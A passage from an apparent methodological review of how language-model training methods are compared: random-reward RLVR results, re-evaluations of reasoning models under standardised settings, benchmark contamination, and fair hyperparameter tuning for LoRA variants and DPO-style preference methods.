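Oertell, Zhan and colleagues made a better comparison by training the same model with four algorithms. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLoo and REBEL, which follow an unbiased estimate of the true gradient. PPO and GRPO, which both use clipping, could raise or lower it substantially. GRPO raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another. Oertell and colleagues also tested GRPO on a choice between two equally good options, without a language model, and it drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the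 start. These results support the idea that GRPO strengthens tendencies the model already has, but they also suggest the 21-point gain is less dependable, since it may vary a lot between training runs.

In a related account, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how spread out the model's choices are, rather than using any information in the rewards.

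The algorithm explains why the model changes, but whether the change helps depends on the model and the task. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, re-examined several surprising claims, including that training on one example can work as well as training on a whole dataset and that rewards needn't be accurate. They found that many of these results appear only when the starting model already does well on the task, as measured by pass@*k*. On harder tasks the unusual methods taught the models little, while ordinary reinforcement learning still worked. If the starting model can already solve most of the problems within a few attempts, almost any training that makes it more consistent will look effective.

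### What survived a standardised test

Before Hochlehnert and colleagues published their re-evaluation in April 2025, developers had been testing their models with very different settings. Oat-Zero's developers used a temperature of zero, a limit of 3,000 tokens and one attempt per problem, while DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a temperature of 0.6, a limit of 32,768 tokens and 64 attempts.

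To see how much such choices matter, Hochlehnert and colleagues took nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and changed one setting at a time. They used MATH-500 and two smaller sets from American competitions, the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and 40 from AMC 2023. These were the largest changes in accuracy they reported:

| What changed | Largest change (points) |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 |
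| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 |
| Computer cluster | 8 |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 |

Higher temperatures generally gave better but more variable scores. One model scored 26.6% on AIME 2024 with both of two software packages, but another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Lowering the output limit hurt every model it was tried on, particularly on problems that need long answers.

Some of these differences are probably chance. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested each unchanged model 20 times with different evaluation seeds, the scores varied by 5 to 15 points. They call these figures standard deviations, but the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent answers can't exceed about 9 points, so the larger figures are more likely ranges. Either way, a single evaluation on AIME is nearly useless for comparing similar models, and they recommend averaging at least ten.

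They then tested published models under one set-up, with suitable templates and settings tuned for each model. They ran the AIME and AMC tests ten times and three larger tests three times. The table gives a selection of their results, in percent:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-1.5B (start)** | 84.9 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS3 (RL) | 84.2 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
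| FastCuRL (RL) | 87.9 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR (RL) | 87.8 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start)** | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| Oat-Zero (RL) | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 82.9 | 15.7 | 10.7 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (start)** | 77.1 | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| OpenThinker (SFT) | 88.3 | 30.5 | 26.0 |
| OpenThinker2 (SFT) | 81.6 | 53.0 | 41.0 |

R1-Distill-1.5B is a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its large model R1. Most attempts to improve it further with reinforcement learning did little. Gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests had been reported for the Open-RS models, but none held up. FastCuRL improved on AIME 2024, but its gain on AIME 2025 wasn't significant. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across tests.

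Reinforcement learning did better on base models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Oat-Zero and two other methods produced significant gains, including 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, but these were generally smaller than the gains from Qwen's own instruction tuning. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' figures, one RL-trained model, Open Reasoner Zero, beat its instruction-tuned rival on five of six tests and scored lower on the sixth (31.6% against 34.9%), although they say it consistently won on all of them.

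They conclude that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generalises better than reinforcement learning. The SFT models improved a lot, even on AIME 2025, which was too recent for much of the earlier tuning to have targeted. But OpenThinker2 scored lower than the older OpenThinker on MATH-500 and slightly lower than its own starting model on another test, so SFT didn't improve scores consistently either.

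The comparison also doesn't isolate the training method. The SFT models learned from reasoning written by much larger models, whereas the RL models learned from their own attempts. R1-Distill had already been trained on a large amount of reasoning from larger models before its RL training began, so the easiest gains were gone. The results are good evidence that copying a stronger model's reasoning was the more dependable way to improve a small model in early 2025, but they are much weaker evidence about how SFT and RL compare when both are given the same information.

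### Extra attempts, missing answers and leaked problems

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Xuan and colleagues, September 2025) also retested published RLVR models, using one prompt family, one answer checker and an average of 32 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, Open-RS3 fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, close to the 29.7% that Hochlehnert and colleagues had found. DeepScaleR fell from 43.1% to 38.5%, but DAPO-Qwen-32B rose from 50.0% to 51.6%. One Nvidia model gained 6.4 points on one test and lost 8.7 on another.

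Tu and colleagues attribute much of this to unequal sampling budgets. They say that papers often report pass@*k* for the trained model and give the starting model far fewer attempts. That would be unfair, but their table is weak evidence that it happens, because most of the reported scores in it are single-attempt accuracies or averages of them. They blame one model's 7.9-point drop on its developers' averaging over 64 attempts, but such an average has the same expected value as a single attempt. Different prompts, different versions of the test or chance are more likely causes. The table also lists only trained models, so it shows that reported scores were unreliable but not how much the gains shrank.

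Their remedy is still sound. Researchers should give both models the same number of attempts at each problem and plot accuracy against that number. If the trained model leads at one attempt but the starting model catches up at 32, the training has mostly made existing abilities more reliable. If the trained model stays ahead, it may have learned to solve problems that the starting model couldn't.

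Missing answers cause a related problem. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues could not extract an answer from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for 2,492 questions, compared with only 63 for an RL-trained model of the same size. On the questions that all the compared models of that size attempted, these two models had almost the same accuracy (17.4% and 17.1%). A score that counts missing answers as wrong would rise simply because the trained model attempts more questions. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether users prefer a guess to "I don't know".

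Even a perfectly matched test can mislead if the model has already seen the problems. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each problem and checked whether they still reached the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so on 58.0% of MATH-500 and 52.5% of AMC 2023. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured it at 64.3% and 56.2% with the full problems, so hiding a fifth of the text lowered its accuracy surprisingly little. A Llama model scored 2.8% and 0% on the same truncated problems.

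This strongly suggests that Qwen had memorised many of the problems, though some endings are easy to guess. Tu and colleagues also point out that Qwen scored zero on truncated problems from AIME 2025, which appeared after its training. That is weaker evidence, because Qwen solved only about 9% of those problems even when given them in full.

Memorisation may also explain why random rewards improve scores, since training might just make a model more likely to recall answers it has already seen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that such contamination makes many of these results unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026) claims to identify the layers where training on meaningless rewards activates memorised answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

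Shao and colleagues' results on newer problems fit the memorisation account better. On AIME 2024, training with random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The same pattern could appear if the 2025 problems were harder, so the comparison doesn't establish that memorisation is the cause.

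More recent work has mostly tried to explain these gains or improve the tests rather than re-measure the seven papers' models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, revised May 2026) argues that current benchmarks can't properly judge progress in reinforcement learning for language models. A later version of *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes many headline gains as "not yet well validated", which fits the evidence better than calling them false.

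### Running the comparison

Researchers should reproduce the starting model's official score before they train anything, checking that the official figure comes from the same set of problems, with the same number of worked examples and attempts. A team that gets 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, when several others get about 64%, should explain the 15-point gap before training. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong is usually the quickest way to do this. Some will contain the right answer in a format the grading program missed, and others will stop mid-sentence at the output limit.

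Once the starting score is right, the team should fix the whole evaluation in one script, including the prompt, template, answer checker, temperature, top-p, output limit, number of attempts and software versions. They should run both models through it on the same hardware. They should also report the share of answers the checker couldn't read for each model, because a large fall after training means the model has learned the format. Publishing every answer lets other people check this.

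A frozen control is an extra check that takes little work. The team runs a copy of the starting model, with no further training, through the entire evaluation as if it were the trained model, using new seeds. Any gain it shows must come from the evaluation. If the team normally tries several temperatures for the trained model and keeps the best score, it should do the same for the frozen control.

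Using identical settings for both models can still be unfair, because training may change which prompt or temperature suits a model. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend tuning these settings separately for each model. The safest approach is to report two comparisons, one with identical settings and one with each model's best settings, chosen from the same options on validation problems. If the gain appears only with identical settings, a user could get the same benefit by changing the prompt or temperature instead of training the model.

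## Tuning every method to the same standard

Identical training settings can be as unfair as identical test settings. PiSSA and plain LoRA, for example, do best at different learning rates.

### Learning rate and curvature

Training makes one small update many times over. The loss measures how badly the model does on its training examples, and the gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest. In the simplest procedure, gradient descent, each step moves the weights θ against the gradient:

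θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η *g*(θₜ)

Here *g*(θₜ) is the gradient at step *t*, and η is the learning rate.

The best learning rate η depends on how sharply the loss curves. For a single weight θ with loss ½λθ², the curvature is λ and the minimum is at zero. The gradient is λθ, so each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. A learning rate of 1/λ reaches the minimum in one step. Above 2/λ, each step lands farther from the minimum than the last, and training diverges.

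Now suppose that method A gives a curvature of 1 and method B a curvature of 10. At a learning rate of 0.1, B reaches the bottom in one step, while A still has 35% of the distance left after ten. At a learning rate of 1, A reaches the bottom in one step, while B's distance from the bottom grows ninefold with every step. Researchers who compared them only at 0.1 would think B much better, and those who used only 1 would think B didn't work.

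A real model has millions of weights or more, and its loss curves differently in different directions. The Hessian, *H*, is the matrix of second derivatives that describes this, and its largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Training diverges in that direction first, so it limits the learning rate for the whole model:

η\* ∝ 1 / λmax(*H*(θ))

In words, the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the largest curvature of the loss.

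Lee and colleagues checked this for five LoRA variants that change only the starting values of the two small matrices, *U* and *V*. Plain LoRA starts *U* at zero. PiSSA fills both matrices with the largest components of the model's own weights, and subtracts the same amount from the fixed weights so that the model's initial behaviour doesn't change. When *U* and *V* start out large, a small change to either one changes their product more, which probably explains why the loss curves more sharply. These were the results for one type of weight matrix in a model with 0.6 billion parameters:

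| Variant | Largest curvature, compared with plain LoRA | Best learning rate, compared with plain LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | about 2 times higher | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | about 2 times higher | 3.2 times lower |
| PiSSA | about 10 times higher | 10 times lower |
| OLoRA and LoRA-GA | up to 100 times higher | 18.2 times lower |

Variants with higher curvature needed lower learning rates, but not in exact proportion. This isn't surprising, because the rule assumes plain gradient descent on a simple valley-shaped loss, and Lee and colleagues measured the curvature only at the start of training. The difference in curvature is a good reason to search lower learning rates for PiSSA than for LoRA, but it can't replace the search.

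### Ten LoRA methods at their best settings

Lee and colleagues ran that search for plain LoRA and nine variants. The variants were the five that change the starting values, three that change how the added matrices enter the model (DoRA, GraLoRA and RandLoRA), and one that changes the optimiser (LoFT). The models were Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B (the number before "B" is the parameter count in billions). The tasks were maths, code, commonsense questions and following instructions.

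For every combination of model and task, they tried up to 16 learning rates, four in each tenfold range. For some combinations they also tried batch sizes (the number of examples used for each update) from 16 to 512 and ranks from 4 to 256. They kept the learning-rate schedule and the choice of layers constant.

The results for Gemma on maths, at a batch size of 64 and a rank of 128, show what a single learning rate can do to a comparison. Each score is the average accuracy of three runs:

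| Learning rate | Plain LoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) | PiSSA's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 | 4.55 |
| 0.00011 | 15.65 | 19.52 | 3.87 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | **20.68** | 3.14 |
| 0.00063 | **20.46** | 19.11 | −1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 |
| 0.0036 | 1.48 | 5.78 | 4.30 |

Researchers who used a learning rate of 0.00002 for both methods could report that PiSSA improves on LoRA by half, while those who used 0.0011 could report that it is clearly worse. With each method at its own best rate, PiSSA led by 0.22 points, but the standard deviation between runs at those rates was almost 0.8.

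The other comparisons came out much the same way. The table gives the gap between the best and worst method once each had its best learning rate:

| Model and task | Methods compared | Gap between best and worst (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, maths | 10 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-1B, maths | 5 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 5 | 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 5 | 1.75 |
| Llama-2-13B, maths | 5 | 1.81 |

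Plain LoRA came last of the five on Gemma, though the gap was only 0.52 points. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the best variant beat plain LoRA by 0.61 points, so most of the 1.81-point gap comes from variants that did worse than LoRA.

On Qwen, the best learning rate for PiSSA was a tenth of LoRA's. On Gemma, it was between a third and a half of LoRA's, depending on the batch size. PiSSA needed the lower rate on every model and task, but dividing LoRA's rate by ten would have given too low a rate for Gemma.

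Some differences remained at particular ranks. On Gemma's maths task, PiSSA was up to 1.67 points behind LoRA at ranks of 32 and below, and 0.33 ahead at rank 256. DoRA's largest gains over LoRA were at rank 8, 1.1 points on maths and 0.95 on code. Init[AB] gained 1.26 points on code at rank 128. These differences may be real, and PiSSA's steady improvement with rank looks more like a pattern than luck. But they are the largest of dozens, each based on three runs, so some are probably due to chance.

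PiSSA also kept working at learning rates at which the other methods failed. On Llama-2-7B at a rate of 0.0011, it scored about 27% on both maths and code, while each of the others fell to almost zero on at least one of the two. The curvature rule would imply the opposite, since PiSSA starts with the sharper loss. For someone who can do only one or two runs, a method that tolerates a poorly chosen learning rate may be worth using even if its best score is no higher.

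Lee and colleagues tested ten methods and four models, but they ran all ten methods only on Qwen for maths and Gemma for commonsense questions. The other comparisons used LoRA and at most four variants, and the one on following instructions used only LoRA and DoRA. The peaks are the highest test scores on each grid, which inflates all of them slightly. No model had more than 13 billion parameters. A variant might still be useful for something other than accuracy, such as preserving the model's existing knowledge.

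They also name an exception, LoRA-One, which they didn't test. Its developers swept a broad range of learning rates and found that it beat LoRA by about 2% on a Llama model. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, a separate project with more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants, likewise reports that well-tuned LoRA matches or beats most of them. So a new variant can be better than LoRA, but a gain at one shared learning rate is very weak evidence that it is. Fewer than 30% of the 64 LoRA papers that Lee and colleagues surveyed had tuned the learning rate.

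### DPO and its rivals

Preference training has the same difficulty, plus another. Rival methods often have settings with the same name but different meanings.

For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, let *s*(*w*) and *s*(*l*) be the change in each answer's log-probability since the start of training. DPO minimises

−log σ( β [*s*(*w*) − *s*(*l*)] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is the coefficient that limits drift. Length-normalised DPO divides each *s* by the number of tokens in the answer. A rival called SimPO also divides by length, but it uses the log-probabilities themselves instead of their change, and it subtracts a margin, γ, that the preferred answer has to exceed.

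For answers of 200 tokens, a β of 2 in length-normalised DPO has the same effect as a β of 0.01 in ordinary DPO. Using the same β for both methods would therefore be even less fair than using the same learning rate.

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues compared these three methods over wide ranges of settings in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024). They objected to the common practice of comparing a tuned new method with a baseline at default settings. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on preferences about safety and helpfulness, then used a separate reward model to score its answers to prompts from a different dataset.

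The methods performed similarly at their best settings. SimPO's average score was 2.7% higher than DPO's, and length-normalised DPO's was 0.3% higher than DPO's. DPO beat SimPO on 47.5% of prompts when both used their best settings, but on only 44.3% when both used settings at the 75th percentile of their own results. Many DPO runs never improved on the starting model.

Ahrabian and colleagues conclude that SimPO and length-normalised DPO are safer choices for people who can't tune much. That may be right, but the ranges they searched affect the comparison. Their values of β covered a fiftyfold range for DPO (0.01 to 0.5) and only a 2.5-fold range for SimPO (1 to 2.5). A wider range will usually contain more bad settings, so DPO would look more sensitive to tuning even if it weren't. They also tried 24 combinations of SimPO's own two settings, against five values of β for DPO, which could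 account for some of SimPO's small lead when the methods' best results are compared.

### An advantage that survived tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) compares eight preference methods. Two of them, ORPO and ASFT, normally combine SFT and preference training in a single stage and have no β. The researchers added a separate SFT stage and a β to both so that they could tune all eight methods in the same way.

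Adding a separate SFT stage was enough to move ORPO from behind DPO to slightly ahead of it. In its usual one-stage form on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ORPO had a win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges answers against those of a fixed reference model. With the added stage, its win rate was 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. In a related set-up, tuning β added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. These versions are arguably no longer the published methods, but a nine-point deficit that disappears after adding one stage and one setting is weak evidence against the idea behind ORPO.

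They then tried at least six values of β for each method, in most cases with four learning rates. On an easy task, summarising Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%. With 500 summaries, that spread is no more than chance would produce. The eighth, ASFT, was a little lower at 87.2%. The eight methods were also hard to tell apart when the same small model answered general requests.

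On larger models, the one remaining difference was that *pairwise* methods beat *pointwise* ones. The pairwise methods are DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, whose loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the two answers. The pointwise methods are APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, which push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the pairwise methods had win rates of 19.0% to 21.5% on ArenaHard, a test of difficult requests, and the pointwise methods had 13.5% to 17.3%. Eight methods can be divided into a top four and a bottom four in 70 ways, so if the grouping were irrelevant, the pairwise methods would have a 1 in 70 chance (0.014) of taking the top four places. On a third model, Mistral 7B, every pairwise method again beat every pointwise one.

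The search included only one learning rate for SimPO on the 8-billion-parameter model. For five of the other seven methods, the best learning rate was the highest or lowest one tried, so the true best may lie outside the range. Three of those five were pointwise methods that did best at the lowest rate, and an even lower rate might have narrowed the gap.

The Mistral results are more reassuring because all four pairwise methods did best at the lowest learning rate, compared with only two of the pointwise ones. A wider search would therefore probably have helped the pairwise methods at least as much. DPO and IPO also beat NCA and ASFT with fewer values of β to choose from (six against nine), so extra tuning attempts don't explain the pairwise methods' advantage. That advantage is probably real for models of this size and this type of data.

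The explanation for this result is less certain. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods waste some of the model's capacity on shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt, and that this loss matters only on tasks of medium difficulty. That fits their results, but it is easy to decide which tasks count as "medium" after seeing where the gap appears.

### Settings that don't carry over

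Researchers often avoid tuning by copying settings from a paper on a similar model. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues tested how well this works for DPO in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026). They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, over grids of learning rates and β values.

The choice of setting mattered more than whether to use DPO at all. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best setting scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, which means its answer would win about 84.5% of the time. DPO improved on the model before preference training by 176 points, a win rate of 73.3%, but the worst settings made the model worse than it had been before. Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting only once, so chance accounts for part of the 295-point gap, but it is unlikely to account for most of it.

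Good settings for one model were often bad for another. The researchers ranked nine settings on every model size. The rankings were similar for the two smallest models and fairly similar among the three larger ones, but the rankings for each small model correlated negatively with those for every larger one. The best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst for the 4-billion one. Changing the preference data had a similar effect. On the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best setting for the original data was the worst for a second dataset.

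The settings from a baseline's original paper may be among the worst available, even for a closely related model. They are reasonable only as a starting point for a search.

Mahadik and colleagues also found that the score used for tuning matters. Choosing the setting with the lowest DPO loss on validation data worked poorly, averaging 0.62 on conversational tests on a scale where 0 is the best setting and 1 the worst. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for conversation was a fifth of the best one for a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. A team that wants fewer harmful answers should therefore tune every method on harmful answers, while checking that the model stays helpful, rather than on whichever metric the training software reports.

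### A tuning protocol

A fair search gives every method the same tuning budget, and that budget should include any tuning done during development. If a method's developers tried 40 settings while inventing it, the method has had 40 trials before the official search begins, though researchers rarely count them.

Each method should have its own search range, centred on what is already known about it. For LoRA variants, Lee and colleagues found that the ordering of the best learning rates was fairly stable across models. LoRA-GA's best rate, for example, was more than ten times lower than plain LoRA's in both of the comparisons that included it. Most of the trials should go to the learning rate. PiSSA reached 16.1% on the maths task with Gemma when they fixed its learning rate at 0.00002 and tuned only the batch size. When they fixed the batch size and tuned the learning rate, PiSSA reached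 about 20.6% at any of three batch sizes. The best learning rate rose with the batch size, so a search that changes one has to allow for the other.

The spacing of the grid also matters. In the Gemma results above, moving one grid step away from the best learning rate, a factor of about 1.8, lowered the score of LoRA or PiSSA by roughly a point at most. Moving two steps, a factor of about 3.2, lowered it by between 1.6 and 7.1 points. A grid with one value per factor of ten can leave a method that far from its best rate, so it is too coarse to judge a two-point gain.

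If the best value is at the edge of the grid, the range was too narrow. Researchers should extend it until the score falls on both sides of the best value, and give the other methods the same number of extra trials. In Mahadik and colleagues' main experiments, for example, the best overall setting at every model size used the lowest β they tried, so they call it a preference within the grid rather than an optimum.

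In the invented example, the researchers might give A and B 20 trials each, using the same training data in every trial. They would count harmful answers on a separate set of validation prompts, pick one setting for each method, and only then use the 300 test prompts.

### Scores against the number of settings tried

A method's best score doesn't show how much searching it took to find. Researchers can show this by plotting the method's *expected validation performance*, which is the score it can be expected to reach after 1, 2, 3 or more trials. Ahrabian and colleagues argue for this kind of comparison because few users can run a search as broad as a research team's.

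Researchers don't need to repeat the search to draw this curve. Suppose they have tried *n* settings, chosen at random from the search range, and sorted the validation scores from worst, *v*₍₁₎, to best, *v*₍ₙ₎. The expected best score from *k* of them is

E(*k*) = Σ *v*₍ᵢ₎ × C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) / C(*n*, *k*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the probability that *v*₍ᵢ₎ is the best of the *k*, which happens when the other *k* − 1 all come from the *i* − 1 settings that did worse.

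Suppose the researchers in the invented example tried four random settings for each method. On the validation prompts, A gave harmful answers 20%, 16%, 14% and 12% of the time, and B gave them 30%, 24%, 18% and 8% of the time. For two trials of B there are six possible pairs. The 8% setting is the best in three of them, the 18% setting in two and the 24% setting in one, so the expected best is (3 × 8 + 2 × 18 + 24) / 6 = 14%. The full curves are:

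| Settings tried | A: expected best (% harmful) | B: expected best (% harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 8.0 |

The familiar "12% to 8%" is the bottom row. Someone who could try only one or two settings should choose A.

The curve depends on the search range, so adding values of β that work badly would make any method look worse, as may have happened to DPO in 2024. Its right-hand end is estimated from very few runs, and here B's whole advantage comes from one setting that may have had a lucky seed. The formula assumes that settings are chosen at random, so it doesn't apply to a search that uses earlier results to pick each new setting.

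### Equal trials or equal compute

With the same curves, comparing the methods at equal compute instead of equal trials can reverse the result. If a run of B takes twice as long as a run of A, four trials of A use as much compute as two of B. The expected results in the table above are then 12.0% for A and 14.0% for B.

Methods also differ in how many hyperparameters they have. Six learning rates and five values of β make 30 combinations for DPO. SimPO also has γ, and trying five values of it would raise the total to 150. Thirty trials would cover all of DPO's combinations but only a fifth of SimPO's, so SimPO's supporters could fairly say that nobody had found its best combination. But a user would have the same problem, so the extra hyperparameter is a real disadvantage of the method.

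As with other resources, which budget to equalise depends on the claim. If researchers say that B can reach a lower rate of harmful answers than A, they should tune both methods until neither improves, even if one needs more trials. If they say that B is the better choice in practice, they should equalise compute. The curve can support either claim if the paper also reports how much compute one trial takes, because readers can then rescale it.

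### When a full sweep costs too much

Sixteen full runs for each method are often impractical. The sound alternative that takes the least compute is to stop most runs early. Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of settings after about 30% of training with the final ranking. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.90 for the three smallest models, 0.76 at 8 billion parameters and 0.63 at 14 billion. Training 16 settings for 30% of the way and then finishing the best three takes about as much compute as seven full runs. The early ranking gets less reliable as models grow, though large models are where people most need the savings. It is also suitable only for choosing between settings of one method, because a method that learns quickly at first may finish behind another.

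Tuning on a smaller model is riskier. Rankings reversed between small and large Qwen models, so the setting that works best on a small model can be the worst one for a large model.

*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) proposes a method called TipSweep for finding a learning rate. A language model is a stack of similar blocks, and TipSweep searches for the best rate on the same model while training only the last block. This takes little compute because the software can store the output of the other blocks and reuse it. For a full run that trains all *L* blocks, the method divides that rate by *L* if the software keeps a precise 32-bit copy of the weights, or by √*L* if it updates rounded 16-bit weights directly. With 32 blocks and a best last-block rate of 0.00064, the full run would use 0.00002 with the 32-bit copy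 and about 0.00011 without it.

The two rules differ because rounding discards very small updates to 16-bit weights. Lowering the learning rate shrinks each update and causes more of them to be rounded away, so the rate doesn't need to fall as far for 16-bit weights.

Chen, Villar and Hayou estimate that this cuts the compute needed to search over 16 learning rates on a 7-billion-parameter model by a factor of about eight, including the final full run. They report that the rules held for SFT and DPO on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and for RLVR on one with 8 billion. But TipSweep covers only the learning rate, and only training that changes the model's own weights, so it doesn't help with LoRA or β. It also picks the rate with the lowest training loss. Since validation loss predicted conversational quality so badly for DPO, a team should still try a few rates around the predicted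 one and compare them on the measure it cares about.

Adaptive search methods help less when compute is scarce. In simulations based on their DPO results, Mahadik and colleagues compared four such methods with random search. With enough compute for about 16 full runs, one of them, CQR, was reliably better than random search. With enough for about two, none was, because the budget had usually run out before there were any results to guide the search.

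A team that can do only three runs per method should try three learning rates, each about twice the last, with the middle one set to the best prior guess for that method. If method B wins at its middle rate while method A is still improving at the edge of its range, the team doesn't yet know which is better. It can report the scores at the rates it tried and say that A's best rate probably lies outside the range tried for A.

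## Choosing settings for each problem, or on the test data

Equal tuning budgets don't settle which problems a setting has to work for, or which data researchers may use to choose it.

Per-problem tuning means searching for hyperparameters separately for each task, dataset or behaviour in a comparison. It shows how well a method can do when an expert tunes it for each problem. Test-set selection means choosing settings by the same score that the paper then reports, which inflates that score. A team can do either without the other. It might tune separately for ten tasks using validation data for each, or pick one setting for all ten by their test scores.

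### Tuning for problems nobody has seen

Tuning settings separately for each problem is legitimate when users will have labelled data for each problem. A company that wants its support chatbot to stop giving legal advice can write a few hundred questions, mark the bad answers and try 20 settings. Results from a paper that tuned for each task give that company a realistic estimate of how well the method would work.

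Much of alignment is different because developers want training to prevent harmful behaviour that nobody has thought of yet, and they have no labelled examples of it to tune on. Suppose the 300 test prompts in the invented example cover six kinds of harm, and the researchers use a different learning rate for each kind. The 8% would then be an average over six different models, but users would get only one, and it might also face a kind of harm that the test prompts don't cover.

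Settings that work on known problems can be poor choices for new ones. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) trained 48 small networks with different settings on each of their biology tasks. They then compared the networks' ranking on validation data with their ranking on the data they would face in use. On tasks about the properties of molecules, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.44 to 0.77, even with some deliberately mismatched test molecules. On two protein tasks the correlation was 0.01 and −0.10, so the validation ranking was no help in choosing settings. In one of these, the networks trained on the less fit variants of a protein and had to predict the fitness of better ones. The network that did best on the fitter variants had about twice the learning rate and four times the width of the one that ranked first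 on validation data.

More validation data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Choosing networks by their internal properties, such as the curvature of the loss, didn't reliably work better either. These were small networks trained on biological data, so the figures don't apply to language models, but a safety method tuned only on known kinds of harm could have the same problem.

### One setting for six environments

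Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, devised a way to check whether a single setting can serve many problems. Reinforcement learning researchers usually test an algorithm in several environments, which are simulated tasks such as balancing a pole, and often tune it separately for each. The benchmark has four steps:

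1. Run the algorithm a few times with every candidate setting in every environment.
2. Put the scores on a common scale, by replacing each one with the share of all scores in that environment that it beats.
3. Pick the one setting with the highest average across the environments.
4. Run that setting many more times in every environment, and report those scores.

Patterson and colleagues tried this on four algorithms and six small environments. They ran each algorithm 250 times in each environment with each of 48 or 72 settings, which gave them a reliable estimate of how well each setting performs. They then sampled from these runs to simulate 10,000 smaller studies.

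DeepQ, a neural-network learner, looked reliable when it had separate settings for each environment. With one setting for all six, it did worse than random actions in Cliffworld and Lunar Lander, because the setting that worked best overall did well in the other four environments but poorly in those two. The overall ranking of the four algorithms was the same either way, so per-environment tuning still identified the best one.

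Some algorithms scored almost 0.4 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they used one setting for all environments instead of the best setting for each. Patterson and colleagues describe such drops as a sign of overfitting to the environment, which is slightly misleading. They found each environment's best setting from 250 runs, so most of the gain from tuning was real, and someone who could tune for that environment would get it.

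Choosing a setting for each environment also takes more runs. In the simulated studies, per-environment tuning with ten runs per setting ranked the algorithms incorrectly up to 31% of the time, depending on the environment. The benchmark used three runs to choose a setting and 250 to evaluate it. It ranked the algorithms correctly overall in every simulated study, with about 20% less compute. This comparison slightly favors the benchmark, because an average over six environments is easier to estimate than a result in one. The benchmark's conclusions about single environments were less consistent.

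The method also helped with a dispute about DDPG, an algorithm for controlling simulated robots. Researchers disagreed about whether the random noise it uses to explore should be correlated over time. With one setting for all 28 environments, Patterson and colleagues found no meaningful difference on average, and correlated noise did better in only ten.

Steps 3 and 4 use the same environments to choose the setting and to report its results, so a good benchmark result doesn't mean that the setting will work in a new environment. Patterson and colleagues came closer to testing this when they chose settings on two environments picked at random and scored them on all six. The ranking of the algorithms then varied widely, even with 100 runs per setting. In Lunar Lander, one algorithm, DQN, often did worse than random with settings chosen on other environments. They therefore argue against tuning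 on a few environments to save compute. The result is also a warning for alignment, where developers have to tune on a few known problems and hope that the settings carry over.

### The objection to tune-and-report

Jordan and colleagues object more broadly to the usual procedure, which they call "tune-and-report". Its error bars omit the variation from tuning, and researchers who use it credit the algorithm with information about the problem that came from the search for settings, such as how much exploration is needed. They then have little reason to invent a method that is easier to use but no better at its best settings.

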